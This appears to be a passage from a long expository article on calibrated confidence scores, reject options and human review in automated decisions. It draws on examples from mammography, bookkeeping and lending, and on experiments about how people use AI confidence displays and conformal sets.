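The idea comes from C. K. Chow, who asked when a machine for reading printed characters should refuse to decide. *ECUASn* (Estienne, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) traces it to his 1957 paper, and what is now called Chow's rule comes from his second paper, in 1970. Chow assigned the same loss to every refusal. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which the loss from refusing case $x$ is $c(x)$ and the loss from an error is 1. The classifier should then refuse whenever its highest probability is at most $1 - c(x)$. In the example, the loss from a refusal is 7/100 of the loss from an error, so the threshold is again 0.93.

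If an error costs 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold rises to 0.975. It never passes 0.98, however much errors cost, because a reviewer who is wrong 2% of the time can't improve on a model that is right more than 98% of the time.

Different kinds of error usually have different costs. Suppose a missed bleed costs 1,000 and a false alarm costs 50, with the same reviewer as before. The software should then decide "no bleed" without review only when its confidence is above 99.4%, but it can decide "bleed" without review at 64% or higher.

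This assumes that the confidence is accurate. At a stated confidence of 0.97, automation appears to cost 3 per case and review costs 7, so the rule lets the model decide. If the model is right in only 90% of such cases, automation costs 10 per case. Over 1,000 cases, the hospital pays 10,000 instead of the 7,000 that review would have cost.

Miscalibration does no harm if it leaves a case on the correct side of the threshold. If the model had been right on those cases 95% of the time, the loss from automating them would have been 5, and the rule would still have chosen the option with the smaller loss. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses this fact to build classifiers that never estimate the exact probability. But Chow's rule performs poorly when the estimated probabilities are far off. Fumera and colleagues proposed a separate threshold for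 each class as a remedy, according to the summary of their work in *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010).

Small changes in confidence scores near the threshold can greatly change the reviewers' workload. In one test in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026), the threshold for accepting an answer without review was 0.90, and a Qwen language model's highest score for its answers to mathematics problems was 0.900015. The rule accepted 73% of the answers. Recalibration lowered the highest score to 0.899516, so every answer went to review. Reviewers would have nearly four times as much work, but if the scores were accurate, the total cost would hardly change, because automation and review cost the same at the threshold.

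### Accuracy against automation rate

People often can't agree on what an error costs. Analysts can still plot the accuracy of the automated cases against the automation rate, the share of cases that the model decides alone, with one point for each threshold. (The research literature calls this share "coverage".)

Model A makes 900 predictions at a confidence of 0.95 and 100 at 0.60. Its accuracy is 91.5% if it decides every case and 95% if it decides only the 90% it is most confident about. A model with the same overall accuracy that ranked all its correct predictions above its wrong ones could decide 91.5% of the cases without error. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) splits the gap between a real model and this ideal into five parts: noise in the outcome, a model too simple for the task, poor ranking, too little data, and differences between the test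 data and the data in use. A better confidence score would reduce only some of these.

With the costs above, letting Model A decide every case costs 8,500 per 1,000 cases, because it makes 85 errors. Reviewing every case costs 7,000. Reviewing only the 100 cases at 0.60 costs 5,200, of which 4,500 is for the 45 errors left in the automated cases. Model B gives every case 0.915, which is below the threshold, so the hospital would have to review them all.

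Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, usually plotting the error rate instead of accuracy, so a smaller area is better. Estienne and colleagues object that this area depends only on how the scores rank the cases, so a badly overconfident model can do as well as a calibrated one. The area also averages over automation rates that a hospital would never use.

In *DEGRE*, Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues trained a small network to predict when an ensemble was wrong. On one collection of head scans with and without bleeding, it reduced the area for ensembles of five from 0.0221 to 0.0043. But at the thresholds they chose, accuracy on the accepted scans rose only from 94.8% to 95.4%, while the share rejected rose from 4.6% to 7.4%. The benefit was clearer with ensembles of three, with accuracy staying at 98% and rejections falling from 10.2% to 5.6%.

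### When reviewers are scarce

The cost rule may call for more reviews than the staff can do. If they have time for 100 cases, the best choice is the 100 in which a review saves the most, where the expected saving is

$$(1-c)E - r - hE.$$

If errors are equally harmful, reviews take equal effort and reviewers are equally accurate in every case, the best 100 cases to review are those with the lowest confidence, so only the ranking matters. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) found that one model's confidence could help choose social-media posts for human review in several settings, even though it was not consistently calibrated.

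Calibration matters again when errors have different costs. Suppose a bank's model makes one prediction about a payment of 50,000 with 0.95 confidence and another about a payment of 500 with 0.60 confidence, and an error costs the full payment. The expected losses are 2,500 and 200, so the bank should check the more confident prediction. If that prediction's actual probability of being correct were 0.999, its expected loss would be only 50, and the bank should check the other one.

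When a person can review only a fixed share of cases, the way those cases are ranked can make a large difference to how many errors get corrected. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), software divided medical images into regions, and a reviewer could correct 10% of the pixels. One method of choosing those pixels removed 43.2% of the errors. Another removed only 14.7%, not much more than the 10% expected from random selection.

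A fixed review budget can also hide a decline in a model's performance. When cases get harder and the model's confidence falls, a confidence threshold sends more of them to review, which may prompt someone to investigate. Under a budget of 10%, the share of cases reviewed stays the same, so it doesn't reveal the change.

*Knowing What You Know* tested a review budget of 20% on bookkeeping software, which proposes categories for financial transactions that people then confirm or correct. A separate model estimated the probability that a bookkeeper would confirm each prediction. The 20% with the lowest estimates went to people, and 92.5% of these needed correcting. The other 80% counted as confirmed, but they contained 29.1% of all the predictions that needed correcting. Choosing the 20% by the software's own confidence instead raised that share to 36.3%.

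These figures imply that about 26% of all predictions needed correcting, so reviewing 20% of predictions could have caught at most 77% of the errors. It caught 71%, close to the maximum. But about one in eleven of the automatically confirmed predictions would still have been wrong, and a better ranking could have reduced that only slightly without more reviews.

### Mammograms and brain scans

A study of breast screening had a more encouraging result. In the Netherlands, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Sarah Verboom and colleagues tested a system that decides alone when it is certain and leaves the other mammograms to two radiologists. The study, described in the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), used 41,469 examinations from Utrecht, half to set the thresholds and half to test them.

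The software was certain about 38% of the examinations, which reduced the radiologists' reading to 61.9% of the usual amount. The combined system found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 for two radiologists, and recalled 23.6 women per 1,000 for further tests, compared with 23.9. The software was better at telling cancer from healthy tissue when it was certain (an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.87 when it was uncertain).

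The model would have confidently cleared one woman whose cancer the screening had found, a 52-year-old with an early cancer in the milk ducts. The first radiologist had also judged her mammogram normal. The study used old examinations that radiologists had already read, and Verboom says a prospective trial is still needed.

Stated confidence did much worse in a test on brain scans. *Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) asked eight openly available models that handle text and images whether a single MRI slice showed a tumour or gross abnormality. The slices came from 150 patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and 100 healthy volunteers.

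On the patients' slices, no confidence threshold brought any model's error rate down to 5% or less on the answers above it, even when the researchers chose the threshold after seeing the results. With a 10% error rate allowed, Gemma-4-12B could decide 24.4% of the slices, and no other model could decide more than 2.5%. Confidence depended mostly on which answer a model gave rather than on whether the answer was correct. When Gemma-4-12B reported a tumour, its average confidence was 0.97 whether it was right or wrong.

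On slices from healthy volunteers, by contrast, InternVL2.5-8B was right 95.7% of the time, so it met the 5% target without referring any to a person. But it recognized only 42.3% of the abnormal slices from patients. A hospital that tested its threshold mainly on healthy people could end up letting the model work without review even though it misses most tumours.

The models were fairly small, and each saw only one slice at a time. The reference also counted changes caused by treatment as abnormal, so some of the errors are debatable. The results are a poor guide to dedicated radiology software, but they are a good reason not to base a threshold on a chatbot's stated confidence without testing it on the patients who will depend on it.

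### Learning to defer

So far, the reviewer has had the same error rate in every case. In reality, a blurred scan may be as hard for a radiologist as for the software. Let $h(x)$ be the probability that the reviewer gets case $x$ wrong. The rule becomes: refer the case if

$$1 - c(x) > \frac{r}{E} + h(x).$$

Suppose the software has a confidence of 0.80 on a blurred scan that the radiologist would misread 25% of the time. The expected loss is 20 if the software decides and 30 if the radiologist reviews the scan, so the software should decide. Now suppose the software has a confidence of 0.94 on a sharp scan that the radiologist would certainly read correctly. The expected loss is 6 if the software decides and 5 if the radiologist reviews it, so this scan should go to the radiologist even though the software is more confident about it.

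In learning to defer, developers train a second model, the rejector, to predict whether the first model or a person is more likely to be right about each case. They need past cases with the first model's answer, a person's answer and the correct answer. Such data are rare, and most studies have simulated the person's answers.

Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, used real readings of 324 chest X-rays, in which radiologists judged whether various diseases were present, with and without help from AI. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, the radiologists alone 91.9%, and the radiologists with AI help 92.3%. Ordinary learning to defer, which chose between the AI and an unaided radiologist, reached 92.0%, no better than the AI alone. A version that could also choose a radiologist with AI help reached 97.5% while referring 38.2% of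 the decisions to radiologists.

The second result is less impressive than it looks because it is the best of many combinations of rejector and input, on a small dataset. Sun and colleagues also pooled the radiologists' readings, so the "person" is an average rather than someone a hospital could assign cases to. A rejector given only the disease in question did as well as any that also received the image or the AI's output. This suggests the gain came from matching each disease to the better reader, rather than from judging individual patients.

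The reviewer's error rate can also depend on who reviews the case. In the bookkeeping study, colleagues kept 99.2% of the corrections made by one group of reviewers but only 5.2% of those made by another. The study grouped reviewers by this same measure, which exaggerates the contrast, but assuming a 2% error rate for every reviewer would clearly have been wrong. Referral itself may also change the error rate. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a finding by Jabbour and colleagues that clinicians who learned that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses than clinicians without any model.

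### Confident errors and random audits

The main weakness of a threshold is that nobody reviews the errors above it. The mammography study could identify the cancer that the software would have missed, and the bookkeeping study could count the errors that its software would have confirmed, because people also reviewed the cases above the threshold, which they would not do in routine use.

Some errors are discovered without review, as when a borrower whom the model wrongly approved defaults. Wrong rejections are harder to detect because the applicant never gets the chance to repay. The cases referred to a person can't supply the missing evidence, because they are the ones with low confidence scores. Recalibrating on them would leave the scores above the threshold unchecked, and the organization relies on those scores most.

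People can check whether the model's confidence is accurate by reviewing a random sample of the automated cases. Suppose a model decides 10,000 cases a month at a confidence of 0.97, and staff audit 200 of them. If the confidence is accurate, they should find about 6 errors. If the model is right only 90% of the time, they should find about 20. If staff raise an alarm at 12 or more errors, they have a 98% chance of catching the problem in a given month, and about a 2% chance of raising a false alarm when the confidence is accurate.

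With the costs used earlier, each audited case costs 7, whereas automating it would cost 3 if the confidence of 0.97 were accurate. The audit therefore costs an extra 800 a month. If the overconfidence went undetected, it would waste 30,000 a month.

The audit itself corrects only about 2% of the confident errors. Its value depends on what people do afterwards, such as raising the threshold or suspending automation for one kind of case. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) examined a hypothetical policy of this kind, based on an audit of rules for allocating donated kidneys. The rules had originally cleared 20,181 kidneys for an automated decision. Under the policy, 86.6% of those kidneys remained eligible, and decisions about the rest went back to people.

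Auditors make mistakes too. If they are wrong 2% of the time, they will disagree with about 5% of predictions from a model that is wrong 3% of the time. Someone should therefore recheck each disagreement before counting it as a model error.

Audits also work less well for rare errors. If the stated confidence is 99.9% but the model is right 99% of the time, it makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases instead of the expected 10. An audit of 200 cases would still find no errors 13% of the time. If the errors all occur in cases of a rare disease, and there are 50 such cases a month, a 2% sample includes one of them a month on average.

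Sampling important or rare cases more heavily helps, as long as the analyst corrects for the uneven sampling. Suppose staff audit 10% of the cases with a rare disease and 2% of the others. Each error they find in the first group stands for about 10 errors, and each error in the second for about 50. Without these weights, the estimated error rate for the whole system would be wrong.

*Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that accepts a prediction only if the confidence is above a threshold and the case has not been randomly selected for human review. The system is more likely to select cases it could learn more from. It uses the reviewers' answers to correct its predictions and adjust its threshold, weighting the answers because the reviewed cases differ from future ones. In tests on language, images, driving and robotics, it needed 25% to 81% fewer human reviews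 than other methods. Its guarantee assumes that the reviewers are always right and that the kind of cases stays the same. Organizations often need audits because neither is certain.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) also offers a guaranteed limit on errors without requiring calibrated confidence scores. Its tests on automated labelling suggest that confidence can reduce audit effort by identifying the cases most worth checking. A referral system can therefore be safe without calibrated scores, provided that people keep checking some of the cases the model is sure about.

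### How a threshold can widen gaps between groups

Referring uncertain cases to a person usually makes the remaining automated decisions more accurate on average. But in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found that it can also widen existing gaps in accuracy between groups, and can even make the automated decisions about some groups less accurate.

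The study used five datasets in which models learn a misleading shortcut. For example, many patients with fluid around the lung have a chest tube, so a model may learn to detect the tube on X-rays instead of the fluid. It then misses the fluid in patients who have no tube. These patients most need a diagnosis, since they may not have been treated yet.

Jones and colleagues divided each dataset into groups by true label and by the presence of the shortcut. They trained ordinary models without telling them the groups, and raised the confidence threshold step by step. Average accuracy improved on all five datasets, but the group with the lowest initial accuracy fared differently:

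- On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from the other, the worst group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75% as the automation rate fell from 100% to 50%. The next group's rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 points.
- On CelebA, photographs of celebrities that the model sorted by hair colour, the worst group's accuracy fell as the threshold rose. The more confident the model was about people in this group, the more likely it was to be wrong.
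- On the chest X-rays, on online comments and on pictures of birds, the worst group's accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

The team also compared the real thresholds with a hypothetical one that kept the same numbers of right and wrong predictions but spread them randomly across the groups. The worst group did worse under the real thresholds, so the referrals favoured groups that were already doing well.

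To explain the pattern, Jones and colleagues gave each prediction a margin, which equals its confidence if the prediction is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. Confidence here is measured on a scale that starts at zero for a coin toss. A threshold removes the predictions with margins closest to zero and keeps those further out on both sides. They proved that when the distribution of margins is symmetric and has a common kind of shape, raising the threshold steadily improves a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and steadily worsens it if it starts below.

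The table shows an invented example with two groups whose margins follow bell curves of the same width. The threshold corresponds to a probability of 0.88. In the last row, a reviewer decides the referred cases and is right 98% of the time.

| | Strong group | Weak group |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if the model decides everything | 84% | 40% |
| Share of cases automated at the threshold | 52% | 33% |
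| Accuracy of the automated decisions | 96% | 32% |
| Accuracy of all final decisions, including reviews | 97% | 76% |

The gap in the automated decisions grows from 44 to 64 points, as in the CelebA result. But the gap in the final decisions shrinks to 21 points, because the reviewer handles two thirds of the weak group's cases and corrects most of the model's errors there. Jones and colleagues measured only the automated decisions and left the rest to future work. Their result is most worrying where referral leads to a long wait or a careless review, or where people assume that a confident prediction is equally reliable for everyone.

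### Training for equal accuracy, and later work

Jones and colleagues also tested a remedy called group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO). Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, so a small group has little influence. Group DRO instead minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst. The resulting models had much more similar accuracy across groups before any referral. As the threshold rose, the worst group's accuracy improved consistently, at about the rate expected if referrals ignored group membership, although small gaps remained for the birds and the X-rays.

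Group DRO requires a group label for each training example, and organizations often lack these labels or don't know which groups matter. Even if groups have equal accuracy before a confidence threshold is applied, the threshold may affect them differently, because its effect depends on each group's whole distribution of margins. In these experiments, group DRO also happened to make those distributions similar.

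Later work has looked at who gets referred as well as accuracy. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) proves that groups have equal automation rates at every threshold only if the confidence scores have the same distribution in each group. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), uncertainty tends to concentrate in under-represented groups, so a threshold often sends more of their cases to people. In the mammography study, the software was more often uncertain about younger women with dense breasts. These women would keep their two radiologists, which may well be an advantage. But a loan applicant may lose the house she wanted to buy while her file waits for a manual check.

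One response is to balance referrals across groups. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) describes work by Yin and colleagues on algorithms that balance abstentions this way, but points out that most methods check only a few broad groups and can miss smaller ones within them. *FairlyUncertain* (2024) found that letting models abstain reduced their error rate but did not make their predictions more balanced between demographic groups.

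An institution can also misuse referral on purpose. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* warns of "strategic abstention", in which an institution uses uncertainty as a pretext to avoid making decisions about people it would rather not serve. A bank could raise the confidence threshold in certain neighbourhoods and let the referred applications wait. Its automated decisions would look accurate, so an auditor would also need to compare referral rates, waiting times and final outcomes across neighbourhoods.

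## How people use the confidence they are shown

When a person makes the final decision, a confidence score helps only if it changes that decision in the right cases. Suppose a doctor orders a further test whenever she thinks the chance of a serious disease is above 10%. If a score raises her estimate from 30% to 60%, the patient is unaffected, because the doctor would have ordered the test anyway. If a score lowers her estimate from 15% to 5%, she no longer orders the test, which is good for the patient if the score is accurate but dangerous if it isn't.

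People can over-rely on an AI by following it when it is wrong, or under-rely on it by rejecting its advice when it is right. A useful confidence score reduces both errors by being high when the AI should change the person's mind and low when it shouldn't.

Hullman and colleagues measure the value of a score as

$$\Delta = L_{\text{without}} - L_{\text{with}},$$

where $L_{\text{without}}$ and $L_{\text{with}}$ are the losses an ideal decision maker would expect without the score and with it. Real people gain less, because they don't make perfect use of the score.

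The value of the model's confidence also depends on what the person already knows. If a doctor knows nothing beyond what the model was given, she can't do better than act on a calibrated probability, and the hospital could just as well automate the decision. A common reason to keep her involved is that she may know more, for example that the patient fell yesterday and takes blood thinners. But then a calibrated 20% is no longer the right probability for this patient, because it is the average over all patients who look the same to the model, most of whom didn't fall.

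### An experiment with overconfident and underconfident AI

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens when the displayed confidence is wrong. Volunteers recruited online judged whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They gave their own answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. People alone were right about 65% of the time, and the AI was right 70% of the time for everyone. The three groups of 42 people differed only in the AI's average confidence, which was 60%, 70% or 80%.

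Participants did ten practice tasks, answered questions about the AI, and then did 30 tasks that counted. They never learned which answers were right. Only 11 of the 42 people with the overconfident AI (26%) recognized it as overconfident, compared with about 33% expected from guessing among the three options. Most people thought the AI's confidence was about right.

This is unsurprising, since they had no feedback. Feedback on ten tasks wouldn't have been enough either, because an AI that is right 80% of the time gets seven or fewer out of ten right about a third of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that an AI is right 70% of the time rather than 80%, a person would need to check about 110 answers and keep count.

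The overconfident AI led people astray more often. Their "misuse rate", the rate at which they switched to a wrong answer from the AI, was 41%, compared with 28% for people with the calibrated AI. (The published numbers fit together best if this is a share of all switches to the AI's answer.)

In a further experiment with 126 new participants, Li and colleagues told people before the practice tasks whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also gave feedback on each practice answer and on the AI's overall accuracy. This time, 74% of those with the overconfident AI recognized that it was overconfident, and their misuse rate was 32%. But these participants also rejected more good advice, and their final accuracy was not significantly better.

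The table shows the results of both experiments as percentages of all decisions. The two middle columns follow from the published averages if people changed their answers only to adopt the AI's.

| Average confidence of the AI (always 70% right) | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Net gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, no warning | 11.7 | 5.2 | 6.5 |
| 70%, no warning | 18.9 | 7.0 | 11.9 |
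| 80%, no warning | 18.7 | 11.5 | 7.2 |
| 60%, with warning and feedback | 13.8 | 6.8 | 7.0 |
| 70%, with information and feedback | 19.1 | 6.6 | 12.5 |
| 80%, with warning and feedback | 13.7 | 5.7 | 8.0 |

Without a warning, people using the overconfident AI corrected as many of their own mistakes as people using the calibrated one, but they changed many more right answers to wrong ones. The warning prevented half of these harmful changes, but it also prevented nearly as many useful corrections. Trust in the AI's predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale, although the predictions were as accurate as before.

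The wording of the warning may have contributed. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that shows 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, while the real gap was 10. People who took the example literally would have discounted the AI's confidence too much. The warning also appeared alongside the feedback, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A more specific message, such as "when this AI shows 80%, it is right about 70% of the time", might have worked better, but a developer who knows this could just display 70% instead.

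### Confident errors on single cases

Even a calibrated AI is sometimes wrong with high confidence and right with low confidence. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues measured how such cases affect people. They gave 184 volunteers 20 difficult logic puzzles with five possible answers each. After a first attempt, participants saw a simulated AI's answer, labelled with high, medium or low confidence. The AI was right on half the puzzles, while people working alone in a pilot study had been right on about 26%.

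The study calls the AI "calibrated" on a puzzle if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and "miscalibrated" if it was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. The advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the eight calibrated puzzles, but by only 2 points on the seven miscalibrated ones. An index of under-reliance, where higher values mean that people rejected correct advice more often, was 0.54 on the calibrated puzzles and 6.29 on the miscalibrated ones. An index of over-reliance was 0.14 and 0.46, respectively.

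This is not the usual meaning of "calibrated", because even with a perfectly calibrated model, one in five of the cases scored at 80% would count as miscalibrated here. The results are better read as showing how much people gain from good discrimination. Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles.

Participants rated the usefulness of each piece of advice on a four-point scale. High-confidence advice averaged 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87, a much larger gap than between calibrated (2.21) and miscalibrated advice (2.09). A company that judged its software by user ratings would therefore gain more from raising the confidence scores it shows than from making them accurate.

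### Recalibrating the score or changing the display

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) tested whether calibrating a model's confidence scores changes how people act. In one experiment, 150 people saw a forecast of the chance of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people played loan officers. They read an applicant's file and rated how likely they were to approve the loan, then saw the predicted chance of repayment and could change their rating. Each person judged 20 cases and learned the outcome after each one.

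Different groups of people saw different versions of the same network's predictions. Recalibration by isotonic regression reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans, but it had almost no effect on people's trust or on how closely their ratings correlated with the predictions.

What did make a difference was a change to the displayed number. Prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky choices, holds that people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. A common formula for the perceived probability is

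$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\bigl(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\bigr)^{1/\gamma}}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.71$, the value the researchers took from a survey of Americans, people treat a stated 90% like 79% and a stated 10% like 17%. The researchers approximately reversed this distortion, so that a calibrated 80% appeared on screen as 94%. For both rain and loans, people's ratings followed the predictions significantly more closely with these more extreme numbers than with the calibrated ones, but their trust still didn't change.

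The finding about recalibration is weaker than it sounds, because correlation is a poor measure of its effect. Isotonic regression keeps the cases in the same order, apart from ties. If a forecast of 90% becomes 75% and people become proportionally less willing to cancel, their decisions change but the correlation stays about the same. A higher correlation also doesn't mean better decisions, because someone who takes the displayed 94% at face value expects one error in 17 and gets one in five.

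Exaggerated confidence can still improve decisions. Stanford HAI's *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022) reported on experiments by Kailas Vodrahalli and colleagues, in which people's final decisions were more accurate when the AI appeared more confident than it should have been. This need not contradict the city experiment. If people ignore an AI that is much better than they are, pushing them towards its advice helps. When the AI is only slightly better, as with the city photographs, pushing them spoils as many right answers as it corrects wrong ones. A developer who exaggerates the scores has to know which situation the users are in, and the users can no longer take the scores literally.

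### When the score ignores the person's own confidence

A calibrated score can be hard to use well even if nobody misreads it. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) assume that a rational person becomes more inclined to act when either her own confidence or the model's rises. They prove that in some situations every decision rule that follows this pattern is worse than the best possible rule, even though the model is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence is also informative.

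This invented example has 400 patients, 100 for each combination of the doctor's own impression and the model's score. The table shows how many in each group have the disease.

| | Model's score 40% | Model's score 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor doubts the disease | 0 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Doctor suspects the disease | 80 of 100 | 30 of 100 |

The scores are perfectly calibrated, since 80 of the 200 patients at 40% are ill and 120 of the 200 at 60%. The doctor's impression is also informative, since 55% of the patients she suspects are ill, compared with 45% of the others. If treating a healthy patient is as bad as failing to treat an ill one, the best rule makes the right decision for 340 patients. But under that rule, when the doctor suspects illness, she must treat at a score of 40% and not at 60%. A sensible doctor would not do this without having seen the table. If she treats more readily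 as the score rises, she can make the right decision for at most 300 patients. Such a pattern could arise if the shadow that raises the model's score usually has a harmless cause in patients whose history makes her suspicious.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call scores aligned if the true probability never falls when the model's confidence, the person's confidence or both go up. With aligned scores, a rational person can reach the best possible decision rule. One way to align scores is to recalibrate the model separately for each level of the person's confidence. In the example, a doctor who doubts the disease would see 0% or 90%, and a doctor who suspects it would see 80% or 30%. This method requires enough past cases at each level, and the doctor must record her impression before she sees the score.

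The researchers looked for this effect in existing data from 471 Americans who had done four tasks with AI advice. People's confidence rose steadily with the AI's score, as the theory assumes. People and the AI together did better than the AI alone in only one task, recognizing cities, where the scores were also best aligned. This is weak evidence, because there were only four tasks and they differed in many other ways. The researchers also advise caution.

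Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, had 703 people play a card game. In each of 24 rounds, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a randomly drawn card was red or black. They then saw the AI's probability of red and could change their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated by design. The researchers varied how well players' impressions matched the AI's probabilities by choosing which cards to show.

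When their first guess was not the best one, players with well-aligned scores switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often. But the card selection also changed what players knew about the pile, so alignment may not explain the whole difference. The cleaner comparison kept the badly aligned cards and realigned the AI's scores, which improved players' final guesses by only about 2 points. The researchers expect a larger improvement from a finer correction with more data.

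Realigning the scores also depends on people having an independent opinion. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found in a randomized experiment that people's confidence in themselves moved towards the AI's confidence. A doctor who has worked with an overconfident model for a year may therefore record a different level of confidence than she would have at the start, and the scores would then need to be realigned with new data.

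### Why a coverage guarantee doesn't settle the decision

Software can show a conformal set instead of a score. This is a list of labels that contains the right one in, say, 90% of cases on average. Hullman and colleagues argue that such a guarantee isn't enough to determine what a decision maker should do, because the set doesn't show which of its labels are more likely.

Suppose a doctor who sees patients online receives a photograph of a skin mark, and the software returns the set {eczema, melanoma}. Failing to refer a patient with melanoma costs 100, and an unnecessary urgent referral costs 10. With a calibrated probability of melanoma $p$, she should refer if $100p > 10(1-p)$, which means whenever $p$ is above 9%. With the set, her decision depends on how she fills in the missing probabilities:

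- She might divide the 90% according to how common the conditions are. If eczema is 20 times as common, melanoma gets 4.3%, and she prescribes a cream.
- She might treat both labels as equally likely. Melanoma then gets about half, and she refers the patient.
- She might guard against the worst case in the set, and refer the patient.

According to work by Kiyani and colleagues that Hullman and colleagues discuss, the worst-case rule is best for a cautious person who knows only the coverage. For someone who wants to minimize the average loss, the set alone doesn't determine a best rule. A doctor with good records could look up how often patients with this set turned out to have melanoma, but then she would be relying on her records rather than the guarantee.

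People use sets in several ways. Some participants in an image-labelling study chose a label first and then checked whether it was in the set, while others used the set to limit the labels they considered. Clinicians interviewed in another study said they would use a set to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous, or to identify patients who should stay in hospital. A 90% guarantee may be too weak for ruling out conditions, particularly rare diseases.

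### Conformal sets help some groups more than others

Conformal prediction sets can still improve decisions. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) provides experimental evidence that people can use them effectively. But Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) found in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* that the benefit may be uneven.

They recruited 600 people for three tasks: naming the occupation of a person in a photograph shown for one second, naming the occupation described in a short biography, and recognizing the emotion in a recorded voice. Each person did 50 trials of one task. Some had no help. Others saw ordinary conformal sets with 90% coverage on average, or sets calibrated separately so that each group of people in the data had about 90% coverage. Many researchers regard equal coverage as the fair choice. (A fourth version used sets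 that were not conformal.)

The table shows odds ratios compared with no help. If people without help are right 60% of the time, an odds ratio of 1.34 raises this to 67%, and 0.91 lowers it to 58%.

| Task and group shown | Ordinary sets | Sets with equal coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, younger people | 1.34 | 1.37 |
| Photographs, middle-aged people | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Photographs, older people | 1.08 | 0.91 |
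| Photographs, age unknown | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| Biographies, women | 1.46 | 1.91 |
| Biographies, men | 1.63 | 1.44 |
| Voices, women | 1.34 | 1.43 |
| Voices, men | 1.36 | 1.12 |

Equalizing coverage widened the gap between the groups in all three tasks. Cresswell and colleagues attribute this to set size. A model that is less accurate for a group must list more labels to reach 90% coverage for that group, and a longer list is less help to someone who has to pick one label. For the photographs, equalizing reduced the largest difference in coverage from 11.4 points to 2.6, but increased the largest difference in average set size from 0.75 labels to 3.16.

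Several of the individual effects, including the apparent harm to older people, were not statistically significant. The researchers also compared the most and least helped groups, and noisy data will always produce some gap between the highest and lowest figures. In the biographies, the gap changed direction, from favouring men to favouring women, rather than simply growing. The overall pattern was the same in three separate tasks, so the evidence for it is stronger than the evidence for any one group.

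Cresswell and colleagues recommend making sets equally large for all groups instead. The sets would then omit the right answer more often in groups that are harder for the model. That drawback may be acceptable when people must choose one label immediately, as they had to here, but a doctor who can order another test may be better off with a longer list that contains the right diagnosis.

Some decision makers can also benefit more than others. In *Fair Decision Utility in Human-AI Collaboration*, Gao et al. (2026) adjusted an AI's confidence to fit the confidence of several groups. In four tasks, this made the benefit more equal between the groups without reducing it overall.

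### From volunteers to professionals

Most of these experiments used volunteers on simple tasks, and the effects will probably differ in size in a hospital or a bank. Li and colleagues expect people to be more conservative when the stakes are high, as in medicine or the military. Professionals also tend to have more information that the model lacks, so a calibrated score is less suitable as their final probability. They can ask for more information before choosing an answer. Some of their mistakes also do more harm than others, whereas most of the experiments counted all errors equally. A doctor who thinks a patient probably has psoriasis may be right to refer them because it might be melanoma, even if it turns out to be psoriasis.

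The tendency to follow higher scores more readily probably holds across many kinds of task, since it appeared with city photographs, logic puzzles, paintings and census data. Experience may not protect professionals from overconfident scores. Radiologists, for example, learn some outcomes, but often months later, and few keep count of how often a score of 95% was wrong. Jabbour and colleagues' finding about models that abstain suggests that clinicians can also respond badly to signals of uncertainty.

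A hospital can measure how displayed confidence scores affect its own staff. For a sample of cases whose outcome will become known, radiologists record a diagnosis before and after they see the software's result. The hospital then counts how many wrong diagnoses they corrected and how many right ones they changed to wrong, separately for high and low scores. If radiologists make nearly as many new errors as corrections after seeing high scores, the display isn't helping much, even if the scores are well calibrated. The trial is biased in that radiologists who must commit to a diagnosis first may be less easily swayed than colleagues who see the score as soon as they open the scan.

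## Why a calibrated score does not show that a model is fair

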